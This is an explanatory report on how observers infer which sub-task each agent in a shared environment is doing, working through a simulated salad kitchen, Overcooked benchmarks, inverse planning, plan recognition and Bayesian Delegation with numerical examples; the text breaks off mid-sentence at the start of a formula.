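# Inferring agents' sub-tasks from behaviour in shared multi-agent environments

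## Sub-tasks, roles and observers in a shared environment

Sub-task inference is the problem of working out which part of a common job each agent in a shared environment is doing, based on the agents' visible behaviour. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. The problem arises whenever agents work side by side without announcing what they are doing. AI researchers and psychologists have both studied it, often in small simulated kitchens.

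Two cooks, Ada and Ben, have to make a salad in a kitchen seven cells wide. A tomato and a knife are at the left end, a lettuce and another knife are at the right end, and a plate is on the counter in the middle. Both cooks start in the middle, one in front of the other, three steps from either end. They move one step at a time without speaking, and chopping takes no extra time. An observer sees Ada step left while Ben stays put.

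Ada is now two steps from the tomato and four from the lettuce, which suggests that she means to chop the tomato. But one step is weak evidence, since she may be getting out of Ben's way or may have set off in the wrong direction. The observer wants to know which sub-task Ada is working on, which one (if any) Ben is working on, and how confident to be after a single step.

If Ben interprets the step correctly and goes right, he reaches the lettuce at step 4, and both foods are then chopped. If he wrongly heads for the tomato too, he finds at step 3 that Ada has got there first. He is then five steps from the lettuce and reaches it only at step 8. Standing still until he is certain also delays the salad, by one step for every step he waits.

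### Goals, plans, sub-tasks and roles

The *goal* is the end state the agents want to bring about, here a plate with chopped tomato and chopped lettuce on it. A *plan* is the sequence of steps by which an agent intends to get there, here walking left, chopping the tomato and carrying it to the plate. A *sub-task* is a part of the larger job with conditions for starting and finishing. Chopping the tomato can start when there is an unchopped tomato, and it is finished when the tomato is chopped. The sub-task doesn't specify the route, so if Ada walked around Ben on the other side, she would be following a different plan for the same sub-task.

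In the salad kitchen, everyone, including the watcher, knows the goal from the start, and the watcher has to infer how the work is divided, whereas in much of the older research the goal itself is unknown. An *allocation* specifies which sub-task each agent is working on at a given moment. With two cooks and two foods to chop, there are four allocations: Ada on the tomato and Ben on the lettuce, the reverse, both on the tomato, or both on the lettuce. In general, *k* available sub-tasks and *n* agents give *kⁿ* allocations, so the number grows quickly with the size of the team. If the watcher also allows for a cook being *idle*, which means making no visible contribution to any sub-task for some period, whatever the reason, each cook has three possibilities and the pair has nine.

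A *joint sub-task* is a sub-task that two or more agents carry out together. In Ada and Ben's kitchen, it is a waste for both cooks to work on one tomato, because either can do the job alone. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where two people have to work together, because one person can use the knife and only the other can reach the tomatoes.

A *role* is a stable pattern in the sub-tasks an agent takes on over an episode (one run of the job from start to finish) or over many episodes. If Ada chops the tomato and Ben chops the lettuce for ten salads in a row, those are their roles. A single step can be evidence about the current allocation, but an observer needs a longer record to identify roles. *Specialisation*, the degree to which agents in a team perform different sub-tasks, also describes behaviour over a longer record.

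### The formal setting

At every step, all the cooks act simultaneously, and their actions in the kitchen's current state produce the next state and a reward that they all share. There is also a list of sub-tasks, some of which must be done after others. Wang and colleagues write this as a multi-agent Markov decision process with sub-tasks, a tuple ⟨*n*, *S*, *A*₁…*A*ₙ, *T*, *R*, *γ*, 𝒯⟩. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions.

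- *n* is the number of agents, here two.
- *S* is the set of states. A state *s* lists the type, location and status of every object and agent, for instance "tomato, left end, unchopped".
- *A*ᵢ is the set of actions open to agent *i*. One action from each agent makes up a joint action **a**, such as (left, stay).
- *T*(*s*, **a**, *s*′) is the probability that the joint action **a** leads from state *s* to state *s*′.
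- *R*(*s*, **a**) is the shared reward.
- *γ* is the discount factor, which makes a reward worth less the later it comes.
- 𝒯 is the partially ordered set of sub-tasks.

Each agent looks for a policy *π*ᵢ(*s*), a rule that picks an action in every state, that maximises expected discounted reward. Ben can see the state but not Ada's policy.

When agents share a reward, a wrong guess about a partner can lower the reward for both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that has prepared for the best possible opponent. In the cooperative game, an agent heads for a branch worth 8 because it expects its partner to choose well, but the partner turns the other way and both end up with 1.

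Each sub-task has *preconditions*, which must hold before an agent can start it, and *postconditions*, which hold once it is complete. The preconditions only partially order the sub-tasks. Both foods must be chopped before the salad is finished, for example, but either can be chopped first. When Ada takes her first step, nothing has been chopped yet, so the watcher can rule out that she is plating chopped food.

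Wang and colleagues express every sub-task as Merge(X, Y), an instruction to bring X and Y to the same place. To make a salad, for example, the cooks can take the tomato to the knife, the lettuce to the knife, the chopped tomato to the chopped lettuce, the mixture to a plate, and the plate to the delivery square. They could also plate the lettuce first and then add the tomato, or the reverse. Merge does not specify who does the work, what route they take or, if both objects can move, where the objects meet.

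The environment gives the agents this list of sub-tasks, so they do not have to discover it. Each recipe is described in STRIPS, a planning language from 1971 in which every action has preconditions and effects. A search through that description finds all the shortest ways of completing the recipe and collects the sub-tasks that occur in them. The formalism has no sub-task to describe what an agent does for any other purpose.

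### Watching and taking part

This report uses *observer* for whoever makes the inference, whether an outsider or a teammate. An outsider who only watches can wait for more evidence and loses nothing by leaving the question open. A teammate has to choose an action at every step with the evidence available, and that choice changes what happens next. For example, if Ben walks towards the lettuce, Ada has less reason to go there, whatever she intended before.

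Most plan recognition methods assume an outside observer that the watched agent does not know about. Researchers call this "keyhole" recognition. Albrecht and Stone's *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018) traces the term to work by Cohen and colleagues in 1981. In "intended" recognition, the watched agent knows about the observer. For example, Ada, who can see Ben, might step left early to show him which food she has chosen. Such *legible behaviour* lets an observer quickly tell the actual sub-task from the alternatives, and is possible only for an agent that takes its observer into account.

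How much an agent can assume about its teammates depends on whether it has trained with them. In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself or with agents that learn alongside it, so it already knows its partners' habits. In *ad hoc teamwork*, it has no earlier training or agreements with its partners and has to learn about them by watching what they do. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* identifies the main difficulty as learning about partners this way while also planning actions and communicating. Wang and colleagues' agents simplify the problem by reasoning as an outside observer would. Each forms its beliefs from the history that everyone can see, ignoring its private knowledge of its own intentions.

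Observers also differ in how much of the environment they can see. Under *full observation* every agent sees the complete state, as in chess. Under *partial observation* some of it is hidden, like the other players' cards in poker. In robot soccer even the actions are uncertain, and a player may have to infer a pass from the ball's change of speed and direction. Albrecht and Stone point out that partial observation makes an agent harder to model because the agent may be acting on something the observer has not seen. If Ben could not see the left end of the kitchen, he would not know whether Ada still had a tomato to chop there.

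The usual formal model for this case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function, and each agent receives an observation in place of the state. Hidden information does not by itself require an agent to infer anything from its partner's behaviour. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that when the initial state and the transitions are deterministic, agents can act optimally by following a fixed sequence of actions, without using observations. Missing information matters when the environment is stochastic and an agent cannot recover the information from what it already observes.

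### Two environments called "Overcooked"

Much of the evidence on sub-task inference comes from two simulated environments modelled on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players run a restaurant kitchen together. Both research groups also call their environments "Overcooked", so here we call Wang and colleagues' version the *Bayesian Delegation kitchens*, after the algorithm tested in them, and Carroll and colleagues' version *Overcooked-AI*.

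A Bayesian Delegation kitchen is a grid of floor and counters, with movable food and plates and fixed knife stations. All agents act at the same time, each moving one cell north, south, east or west or staying still. An agent stays where it is if it tries to enter a counter, another agent or a cell that another agent is entering. Agents pick up an object by moving into it, put it down by moving into a counter, and chop food by carrying it to a knife. Each agent can hold one object at a time, and agents cannot hand objects directly to each other. An episode ends when the finished dish reaches the delivery square or after 100 steps.

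There are three recipes: a chopped tomato, a chopped tomato and a chopped lettuce served separately, and the two combined in a salad. The three layouts differ only in where the counters stand. In Open-Divider, agents can walk between both halves of the room. In Partial-Divider, they must go through a narrow gap. In Full-Divider, each agent is confined to one half, so they have to pass food across the counter.

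In Overcooked-AI, two players repeatedly make and deliver soup. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 steps, fetch a dish, fill it and serve it. Every delivery gives both players a reward of 20. Carroll and colleagues counted the reward over 400 steps. The six actions are moving in one of four directions, waiting, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) states that when two players try to enter the same cell, neither moves.

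Each of the five original layouts poses a different difficulty. Cramped Room is so small that players easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for some jobs than for others. Players in Coordination Ring have to get around each other on a loop, and in Forced Coordination neither player can serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across the central counter instead of carrying them round, a strategy that is easy to miss. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports scores on all five layouts.

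| | Bayesian Delegation kitchens | Overcooked-AI (original version) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | two or three | two |
| Job | one recipe, delivered once | as many soups as possible |
| Food | tomato and lettuce, to be chopped | onions, to be cooked |
| Built-in waiting time | none | 20 steps per soup |
| Sub-tasks | listed, with pre- and postconditions | not part of the formal model |
| What the agents see | the whole state | the whole state |

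The row on sub-tasks matters most for inference. The Bayesian Delegation kitchens have a fixed list of possible sub-tasks. The formal model of Overcooked-AI contains states, actions and rewards but no sub-tasks, so researchers who want to use sub-tasks such as "fetching an onion" or "serving" define them themselves. Players still need to divide the work. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) gives the example of two players who each fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking.

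Carroll and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a human player stands near the dishes and a finished soup while the AI player faces a pot that still lacks onions. Because of the layout, it would be best if the human turned round and added an onion while the AI served the soup. But the human seems about to pick up a dish. An AI player that expects its partner to act optimally will go for a dish too, and the pot will stay unfilled.

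The rules of "Overcooked" vary between papers, even among descendants of Overcooked-AI, so a reader has to check which ones apply. In the 2019 code, a pot starts cooking automatically once it holds three items. A later version adds tomatoes and set orders, and requires an extra "interact" to start cooking. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) removed that step because it noticeably changed the game for human players. The players in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) make tomato soup. *NestRL* (2026) cites Carroll and colleagues for its environment, but its players chop, choose among several recipes and see only part of the kitchen.

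Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to limit what each agent can observe. Each agent sees only the cells around it, a five-by-five window in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), and in some layouts only one agent sees the recipe. The other must then infer the dish from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot, as agents must in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026). Collab-Overcooked, which *DuoCook* (2026) lists as a related environment, is a text version for language models. Again only one agent knows the recipe, but the two can send each other messages.

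### Origins of the problem

In AI the problem began as *plan recognition*, identifying an agent's goal and plan from its actions. Albrecht and Stone cite work by Schmidt and colleagues from 1978, and during the 1980s researchers used such methods in dialogue systems to infer what a user wanted. Kautz and Allen (1986), who also used a cooking example (making pasta), gave the observer a library of plans broken into smaller actions and searched for the plans that would account for every observed action. Charniak and Goldman (1993) attached probabilities to the plans. A library is tedious to write, and it fails when an agent does something the library's author left out. Ramírez and Geffner (2009) therefore replaced it with a planner. They gave the observer a model of the environment and a set of possible goals, and kept the goals for which an optimal plan contained the observed actions in the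 right order.

Psychologists came to the question through *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. In Wimmer and Perner's classic test of false belief, a child sees a toy moved while its owner is away and has to say where the owner will look for it. Children begin to read intentions earlier, and *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites findings that those aged 12 to 18 months can infer what an adult is trying to do and help. The review also says that many computational models of theory of mind assume people see one another as maximising reward and minimising cost. In one experiment based on this assumption, people and a model used the path of a figure crossing a campus in search of lunch to infer which food truck it wanted and where it believed the trucks were.

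Baker and colleagues (2009) combined the planner and the psychology in a Markov decision process, and the Bayesian Delegation kitchens build on this work. In *inverse planning*, the observer infers a goal or sub-task by working out which one would make the observed actions a sensible plan. Ada's step to the left is sensible if she is going for the tomato but a mistake if she is going for the lettuce, because it lengthens that walk from three steps to four. How far the step counts against the lettuce depends on how often the observer expects Ada to make mistakes. The *rationality parameter* *β* represents this expectation as a single number measuring how reliably agents choose their best action. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to calculate a probability for each sub-task.

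## Inferring one agent's sub-task from its actions

To apply inverse planning to Ada, the observer estimates how useful each action would be for each sub-task, turns these values into action probabilities, and updates the sub-task probabilities when she acts. Only Ada moves here, but if two cooks were active, the observer would do the same calculation over whole allocations of sub-tasks to cooks.

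### The calculation step by step

At the start, Ada's only candidate sub-tasks are chopping the tomato and chopping the lettuce ("tomato" and "lettuce" for short). The observer needs a *prior*, a probability for each sub-task before Ada has moved. Wang and colleagues give no weight to sub-tasks that cannot start yet, and more weight to those an agent can finish sooner. Ada is three steps from either food, so both sub-tasks start at 0.50.

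The value *Q*(*s*, *a*, *τ*) is the reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then does its best to complete sub-task *τ*. If each time step gives a reward of −1, this value is minus the number of steps Ada needs. For "tomato", stepping left has a value of −3, because she then needs two more steps. Standing still wastes a step (−4), and after stepping right she needs four more (−5). For "lettuce", the values for left and right are swapped.

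A *softmax* function turns these values into probabilities. It gives better actions a higher probability without ruling out the worse ones, which is how the observer allows for mistakes:

*P*(*a* | *s*, *τ*) = exp(*β Q*(*s*, *a*, *τ*)) / Σ exp(*β Q*(*s*, *a*′, *τ*))

The sum runs over all the actions *a*′ open to Ada, so the probabilities add up to 1. With the rationality parameter *β* set to 1, the probabilities are as follows.

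| Ada's action | Value for "tomato" | Probability if "tomato" | Value for "lettuce" | Probability if "lettuce" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | −3 | 0.67 | −5 | 0.09 |
| stay | −4 | 0.24 | −4 | 0.24 |
| right | −5 | 0.09 | −3 | 0.67 |

Bayes' rule then multiplies each sub-task's prior by the probability of the observed action:

*P*(*τ* | *a*, *s*) ∝ *P*(*τ*) × *P*(*a* | *s*, *τ*)

When Ada steps left, "tomato" gets 0.50 × 0.665 = 0.333 and "lettuce" gets 0.50 × 0.090 = 0.045. Dividing both by their total gives 0.88 for "tomato" and 0.12 for "lettuce".

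These results become the priors for her next action. Ada is now nearer the tomato, so every value for "tomato" rises by 1 and every value for "lettuce" falls by 1. The softmax depends only on the differences between the values of an agent's options, which haven't changed, so the probabilities in the table still apply. A second step left raises the probability of "tomato" to 0.98.

Each step left multiplies the odds on "tomato" by exp(2*β*), or about 7.4 when *β* is 1, and each step right divides them by the same factor. If Ada steps left and then right, the probability returns to 0.50. Standing still is equally likely under both sub-tasks, so it leaves the probability at 0.50, although it can become informative once the observer considers why a cook might wait.

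If Ben is the observer, he should update only on Ada's actions, not his own. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe how an assistant that has not moved yet may otherwise treat its own inactivity as evidence that the human's goal requires no help. An outside observer can use both agents' actions, but Ben chose his own without knowing Ada's goal, so they give him no evidence about it.

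### How much to trust a single step

The choice of *β* determines how quickly the observer becomes confident.

| *β* | Probability of a step left if "tomato" | "Tomato" after one step left | "Tomato" after two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |

At *β* = 0 the observer expects Ada to move at random, so her actions carry no information. As *β* grows towards infinity, the observer expects her to choose the best action every time.

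If *β* is too low, a teammate becomes confident about the sub-task too late for the inference to be useful. At *β* = 0.1, the probability that Ada wants the tomato is only 0.65 when she reaches it after three steps. If *β* is too high, one misleading step is enough to convince the teammate. Suppose Ada wants the lettuce but first steps left to let Ben pass. At *β* = 3, Ben is now almost certain that she wants the tomato, so he sets off for the lettuce himself. In the limit of perfect rationality, Ben can't correct this mistake even if Ada then steps right, because a step left followed by a step right has probability zero under both sub-tasks.

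A value of *β* can also be interpreted only if the units of the rewards are known. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, set *β* to 6 in an environment where each action subtracts 2 from the reward. This is equivalent to a *β* of 12 in Ada's kitchen, where each step subtracts 1.

The observer can treat *β* as another unknown instead of fixing its value, an option that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include in their 2024 model. For example, an observer might think 0.1 and 3 equally likely at first. After Ada's first step left, the probability of "tomato" is then 0.81, compared with 0.998 if *β* were fixed at 3. If she then steps right, the two sub-tasks are equally likely again, but the probability that *β* is 0.1, which would make her steps a poor guide to which food she wants, has risen from its initial 0.50 to 0.98.

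### Comparing the costs of whole plans

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, judged whether behaviour suits a goal by comparing whole plans instead of values for individual actions. Their program checks whether one of the shortest plans for a goal fits the observations. It adds the observations to the goal as extra conditions and runs a planner. The goal passes if the shortest plan is the same length with and without these conditions. After Ada's step left, "tomato" passes because its shortest plan still takes 3 steps, while "lettuce" fails because its shortest plan has grown from 3 steps to 5.

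The method selects goals but does not rank them, and it assumes perfectly efficient agents. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, removed both limitations a year later. They replaced the test with a cost difference:

Δ(*τ*, *O*) = *c*(*τ*, *O*) − *c*(*τ*, not *O*)

Here *c*(*τ*, *O*) is the cost of the cheapest plan that completes *τ* and contains the observed actions *O*, and *c*(*τ*, not *O*) is the cost of the cheapest plan that completes *τ* without containing them. The probability of the observations is then

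*P*(*O* | *τ*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*β* Δ(*τ*, *O*)))

and Bayes' rule does the rest. In Ada's kitchen, the cheapest plan for the tomato that begins with a step left costs 3, and the cheapest that begins in any other way costs 4, so Δ is −1. For the lettuce the costs are 5 and 3, so Δ is 2. With *β* = 1, the probability of "tomato" rises to 0.86 after one step left and 0.98 after two, close to the 0.88 and 0.98 from the action-by-action calculation.

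Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the gain with an agent that wanders across an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six destinations. Its path is not part of a shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 method would reject all six. The cost differences instead point to three destinations until step 3, two after step 7, and only the correct one by step 11.

 One of the two destinations favoured after step 7 was already among the first three.

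The method needs two runs of an ordinary planner per goal and works even if the observer misses some of the actions. Ramírez and Geffner point out that Baker and colleagues' 2009 method, by contrast, needs values for all actions, states and goals, and a complete record of the agent's actions so far. However, the cost-based method is cruder because it considers only the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If a goal has four plans of equal lowest cost and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives the observations a probability of one half, although it should be one quarter. The cost-based method also requires actions with predictable effects and an initial state that both agent and observer know.

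One of their tests used a kitchen in which the observer had to tell whether someone was making breakfast, lunch or dinner. The observer saw only a sample of the times the person took an object or used an appliance. With 10% of the actions, the correct meal ranked first or tied for first in 88% of the problems, and with 50% it always did. Ties were common, and even with all the actions, an average of about 1.5 of the three meals ranked first. A fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds did as well as an optimal one, and at 50% it took 0.7 seconds per problem instead of 219. The fast planner was less reliable when the task was to identify which of 20 words someone was spelling with blocks. With 50% of the actions, it ranked the right word first or tied for first in only 54% of problems, while the optimal planner always did.

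### Agents that move on, change their minds or plan badly

So far Ada has had only one sub-task, but once she has chopped the tomato, she will carry it back to the plate in the middle. An observer who kept using the first calculation would count each step to the right as evidence for "lettuce". Wang and colleagues' agents avoid this by starting again from fresh priors whenever someone completes a sub-task or a new one becomes possible.

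Nakahashi and colleagues instead infer the whole sequence of subgoals behind a path. They divide the path at the points where the agent reaches each subgoal, and judge each action only against the subgoal the agent was pursuing at the time. The probability of the path is the product of the probabilities of all its steps. Their model also infers how many sequences there are, because the same job can involve different sequences on different occasions. It uses a prior that favours explaining several paths with one sequence.

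In a test of the model, 29 adults watched workers collect items in a simulated warehouse. For each of 22 jobs, the participants saw eight paths and inferred how many lists of items the job had and what was on each list. The model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.973. The correlation was 0.644 for a version that analysed each path separately and 0.495 for one that assumed a worker wanted every item on the path. Detours were the clearest evidence. When all eight workers went out of their way to pass item 5, both the participants and the model inferred that item 5 was the only one on the list.

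Neither approach deals well with an agent that abandons a sub-task halfway. Suppose Ada takes two steps left towards the tomato, changes her mind and turns back. With *β* = 1, the basic calculation still gives "tomato" a probability of 0.88 after her first step right and 0.50 after her second. The observer can react faster by allowing for a 10% chance that she switches sub-task before each step. The probability of "tomato" then falls to 0.49 after the first step right and 0.11 after the second. However, this makes the observer slightly less confident while she is walking steadily, with a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.98 after her two steps left.

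An agent may also keep the same goal throughout but plan badly. The softmax models mistakes as independent slips in carrying out an otherwise perfect plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models mistakes in the planning itself. Its simulated agent searches only a limited number of possible states, heads for the most promising one it has found, and plans again when it gets there. The length and direction of the search vary at random. Such an agent can use up its only key on a nearby door and find out too late that it needed two keys to reach its goal. An observer with this model can still identify the goal after the failure.

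The difference shows most clearly when an agent turns back. If mistakes are random slips, a few steps in the opposite direction may just be more slips. If they come from poor planning, the agent normally sticks to its plan, so turning back suggests that it has made a new one. In one of the 2020 experiments, an agent in a maze picked up a key, which suggested that it wanted a yellow gem, then went back for a second key that it needed for a blue one. At that point, people's inferences and the planning model's both switched to the blue gem, but those of a model that assumed random slips still favoured the yellow one. Over ten such paths, the planning model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89 and the other model's at 0.51. The gap is large, but it comes from a pilot study with eight participants.

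Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested how wrong assumptions about the agent affect the observer's inferences. Three quarters of the way through a path in the maze, the planning model ranked the correct goal first in 73% of cases when its settings matched the agent's. This fell to 53% when the agent gave up its searches much sooner than the model assumed. It rose to 90% when the agent estimated distances better than the model assumed, presumably because efficient behaviour is easier to interpret. On paths from five human players, the figure was 79% in the maze and 73% in a word-spelling task, although nobody had fitted the model to how people plan.

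### Inferring a sub-task from a snapshot

Sometimes the observer sees no actions. Ben might come into the kitchen and find Ada one cell from the tomato, without knowing where she started. He has to consider both where she might be going and where she might have come from.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, calculate this by summing over all the paths to a goal that pass through the observed position. They weight each path by how likely a rational agent would be to take it, divided by the path's length. They divide by length because they assume the snapshot could have come from any moment along the path, so a snapshot from a longer path is less likely to show the agent at any particular point.

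Suppose that Ada could have started in any of the salad kitchen's seven cells and always takes the shortest route. She passes through the cell next to the tomato from six of the seven starting points if she is heading for the tomato, but from only two if she is heading for the lettuce, and both of those walks are long. If we glimpse her once in that cell, the probability that she is heading for the tomato is 0.84.

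In larger environments there are too many paths to add up, so a program has to sample them. An earlier method simulated agents from possible starting points and discarded every path that missed the observed position. Even in a seven-by-seven grid, it needed more than 300,000 simulated paths per goal. Chandra and colleagues start from the observed position instead. They simulate the agent forwards to the goal and trace its path backwards, favouring earlier positions from which it would have been likely to move to the current one. At each step back, the program randomly decides whether to stop, and it reweights the result to avoid bias from stopping early. They borrowed these techniques from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera.

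The new method needed only ten samples per goal to get comparable results in the small grid. Chandra and colleagues then tried harder problems, including one in which someone spelling a word with blocks had to leave the room because of a fire alarm. The observer had to work out from the blocks alone which word the person was spelling and which blocks they had touched. The researchers measured how far the ten-sample estimates were from estimates based on 1,000 samples, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

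| Problem | Earlier method, 10 samples | New method, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with two entrances | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Maze, agent holding no key | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Blocks left on the table | 0.985 | 0.358 |

The improvement is consistent, but an error of 0.358 means ten samples are not really enough for the blocks. Chandra and colleagues also compared the model with 200 participants in each experiment and found strong correlations in all three kinds of problem. The study therefore gives stronger support to the account of what people infer from a snapshot than to the idea that they infer it from a handful of samples.

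### Shared paths and long lists of hypotheses

No choice of *β* helps the observer distinguish two sub-tasks that call for the same actions. If a cucumber lay beside the tomato, Ada could be fetching the tomato, the cucumber or the lettuce, and each would start with a probability of one third. After one step left, the tomato and cucumber would both be at 0.47 and the lettuce at 0.06. After two, the tomato and cucumber would each be close to 0.50. Ada could walk all the way to the left end, and the observer would still have no reason to favour one over the other. Huber, Durfee and Wellman (1994), in *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition*, observed that a single action usually serves several goals and that it takes a sequence of actions to tell them apart. However, a sequence helps only if the paths separate before the observer has to act.

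When an agent's actions fit several sub-tasks, other evidence can sometimes show which one it is pursuing. In Nakahashi and colleagues' warehouse, passing an item on the shortest route gave no direct evidence that the worker wanted it. Participants and the model could still identify such items from several paths, because the workers passed them too consistently for coincidence. The assistant in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2024 model combines actions with spoken requests, so each can clarify the other when both are ambiguous.

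Planning for every hypothesis is also slow. With 20 possible words, the cost-difference method has to solve 40 planning problems, and the optimal planner took about 20 minutes or more per case. Calculating action values for every state can be even slower. In the maze from the 2020 experiments, which has about 100,000 states and only three goals, the standard method had not produced usable values after 3,326 seconds of preparation.

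Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reduced the work by planning only as far as the agent has moved. Their program keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the agent acts, the program gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action and extends a plan only when it runs out. This cut the preparation in the maze to 3.3 seconds. In a taxi task with just 125 states, however, the standard method was faster and, late in the path, more accurate, so planning this way helps mainly in larger environments.

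Chandra and colleagues' program still considers every goal, so doubling the number of goals doubles its running time. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes an observer that uses what it sees to propose a few goals, then tests them by inverse planning. For instance, when someone stacks the letter block *i* on *n*, the word "pink" becomes a candidate, and the next block can make that goal more or less likely. The observer does not have to plan for every word in advance, but it may never test a goal that nothing in the scene suggests.

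## Inferring which agents are working on what

Suppose Ada steps left as Ben steps right. The simplest way to infer what the pair is doing is to score each cook's step separately and multiply the scores. Both cooks are three steps from either food, so the four allocations start with equal priors of 0.25. With *β* = 1, a cook steps towards the food they want with probability 0.665 and away from it with probability 0.090.

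| Allocation | Ada's step left | Ben's step right | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada tomato, Ben lettuce | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.443 | 0.776 |
| Ada lettuce, Ben tomato | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Both tomato | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.105 |
| Both lettuce | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.060 | 0.105 |

The cooks have probably divided the work. The observer is less sure of the whole allocation (0.776) than of either cook's sub-task alone (0.88), because the allocation is right only if both sub-tasks are. Otherwise, the table gives the same results as a separate calculation for each cook. The two allocations with Ada on the tomato add up to 0.88, the same probability the observer calculated from her step when nobody else was moving.

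### Why separate scores fall short

Observers usually expect teammates to split up the work, so each cook's actions are also evidence about what the other is doing. If the observer knows that Ada and Ben never go for the same food, only the first two allocations remain, and the probability that Ada is on the tomato and Ben on the lettuce rises to 0.98. This knowledge matters even more if Ada steps left while Ben stays put. Scoring the cooks separately makes Ben equally likely to want either food, but ruling out a shared target raises the probability that he will take the lettuce to 0.88.

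Cooks also get in each other's way. If boxes on the floor leave only a single row of cells and Ben is standing immediately to Ada's left, she can't go left at the moment. Staying put is then as good as anything else she could do if she wants the tomato, but it wastes a step if she wants the lettuce. With *β* = 1, and assuming that Ben moves away at the next step, seeing her stay raises the probability of "tomato" to 0.67, whereas the calculation for one cook would leave it unchanged.

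Agents also respond to each other. If Ben steps left and then right, his score, considered alone, returns to 0.50. If the observer also noticed that Ada reached the tomato's side of the kitchen first, a better explanation is that Ben wanted the tomato, saw that she was closer and switched to the lettuce. Some behaviour makes sense only as part of a joint sub-task. In a kitchen with a counter down the middle, Ada might leave an unchopped tomato on the counter, which achieves nothing unless Ben picks it up from the other side.

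Taking whole allocations as hypotheses solves this problem but creates a long list.

| Sub-tasks available | 2 agents | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 3,125 | 9,765,625 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

An observer can avoid most of this work by scoring each agent separately. With ten agents and five sub-tasks, 50 action probabilities are enough to find the best allocation, because the observer can choose each agent's best sub-task independently. This fails when the value of Ben's step depends on what Ada is doing.

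### Bayesian Delegation

Wang and colleagues designed Bayesian Delegation for agents that have to infer the allocation of sub-tasks and act on it at the same time. Each agent runs its own copy of the algorithm, and the agents have no central controller and exchange no messages.

The agent first gives every allocation a prior. An allocation gets zero if it includes a sub-task that cannot start yet. For the others,

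*P*(*ta*) ∝ Σ 1 / *V*_τ(*s*)

where *ta* is an allocation, the sum runs over the sub-tasks *τ* in it, and *V*_τ(*s*) is the estimated cost of completing *τ* from state *s*. If the cost is simply the number of steps, Ada and Ben's starting positions favour neither way of dividing the work. Had Ada started one step further left and Ben one step further right, sending each cook to the nearer food would get a weight of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and sending each to the further food would get 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The sensible division would be twice as likely before anyone moved.

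The agent then multiplies the prior by the likelihood of everything the team has done since the last reset:

*P*(*ta* | *H*) ∝ *P*(*ta*) × Π *P*(**a**ₜ | *sₜ*, *ta*)

*H* is the history of states and joint actions, and the likelihood of each joint action is the product of the agents' softmax probabilities for their sub-tasks in *ta*. Wang and colleagues set *β* to 1.3 and penalised each time step by 1, plus another 0.1 for moving. With these settings and equal priors, the value in the first row of the table above would be 0.89 instead of 0.776.

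Next, the agent picks the most probable allocation and takes on the sub-task it is assigned there. If Ben's best guess is "Ada tomato, Ben lettuce", he goes for the lettuce. He acts as if this allocation were certain, and the other three affect his behaviour only if one of them becomes the most probable.

Bayesian Delegation deliberately counts Ben's own step as evidence, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against an assistant treating its own actions that way. Ada and Ben both reason from the history that everyone can see, so they tend to infer the same allocation, and when they do, they have divided the work without speaking. However, a detour by Ben can change his own mind about what he is supposed to be doing. Ada and Ben can also disagree, because each estimates the action values with a separate, partly random planner and may draw different conclusions from the same history.

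What happens next depends on whether the chosen allocation gives the agents separate sub-tasks or a shared one. If they have *separate sub-tasks*, Ben first predicts how Ada would carry out hers if everyone else stood still. This simple prediction is a "level-0" model, *π*⁰. He then treats Ada as a moving part of the kitchen by building her predicted actions into the transition function:

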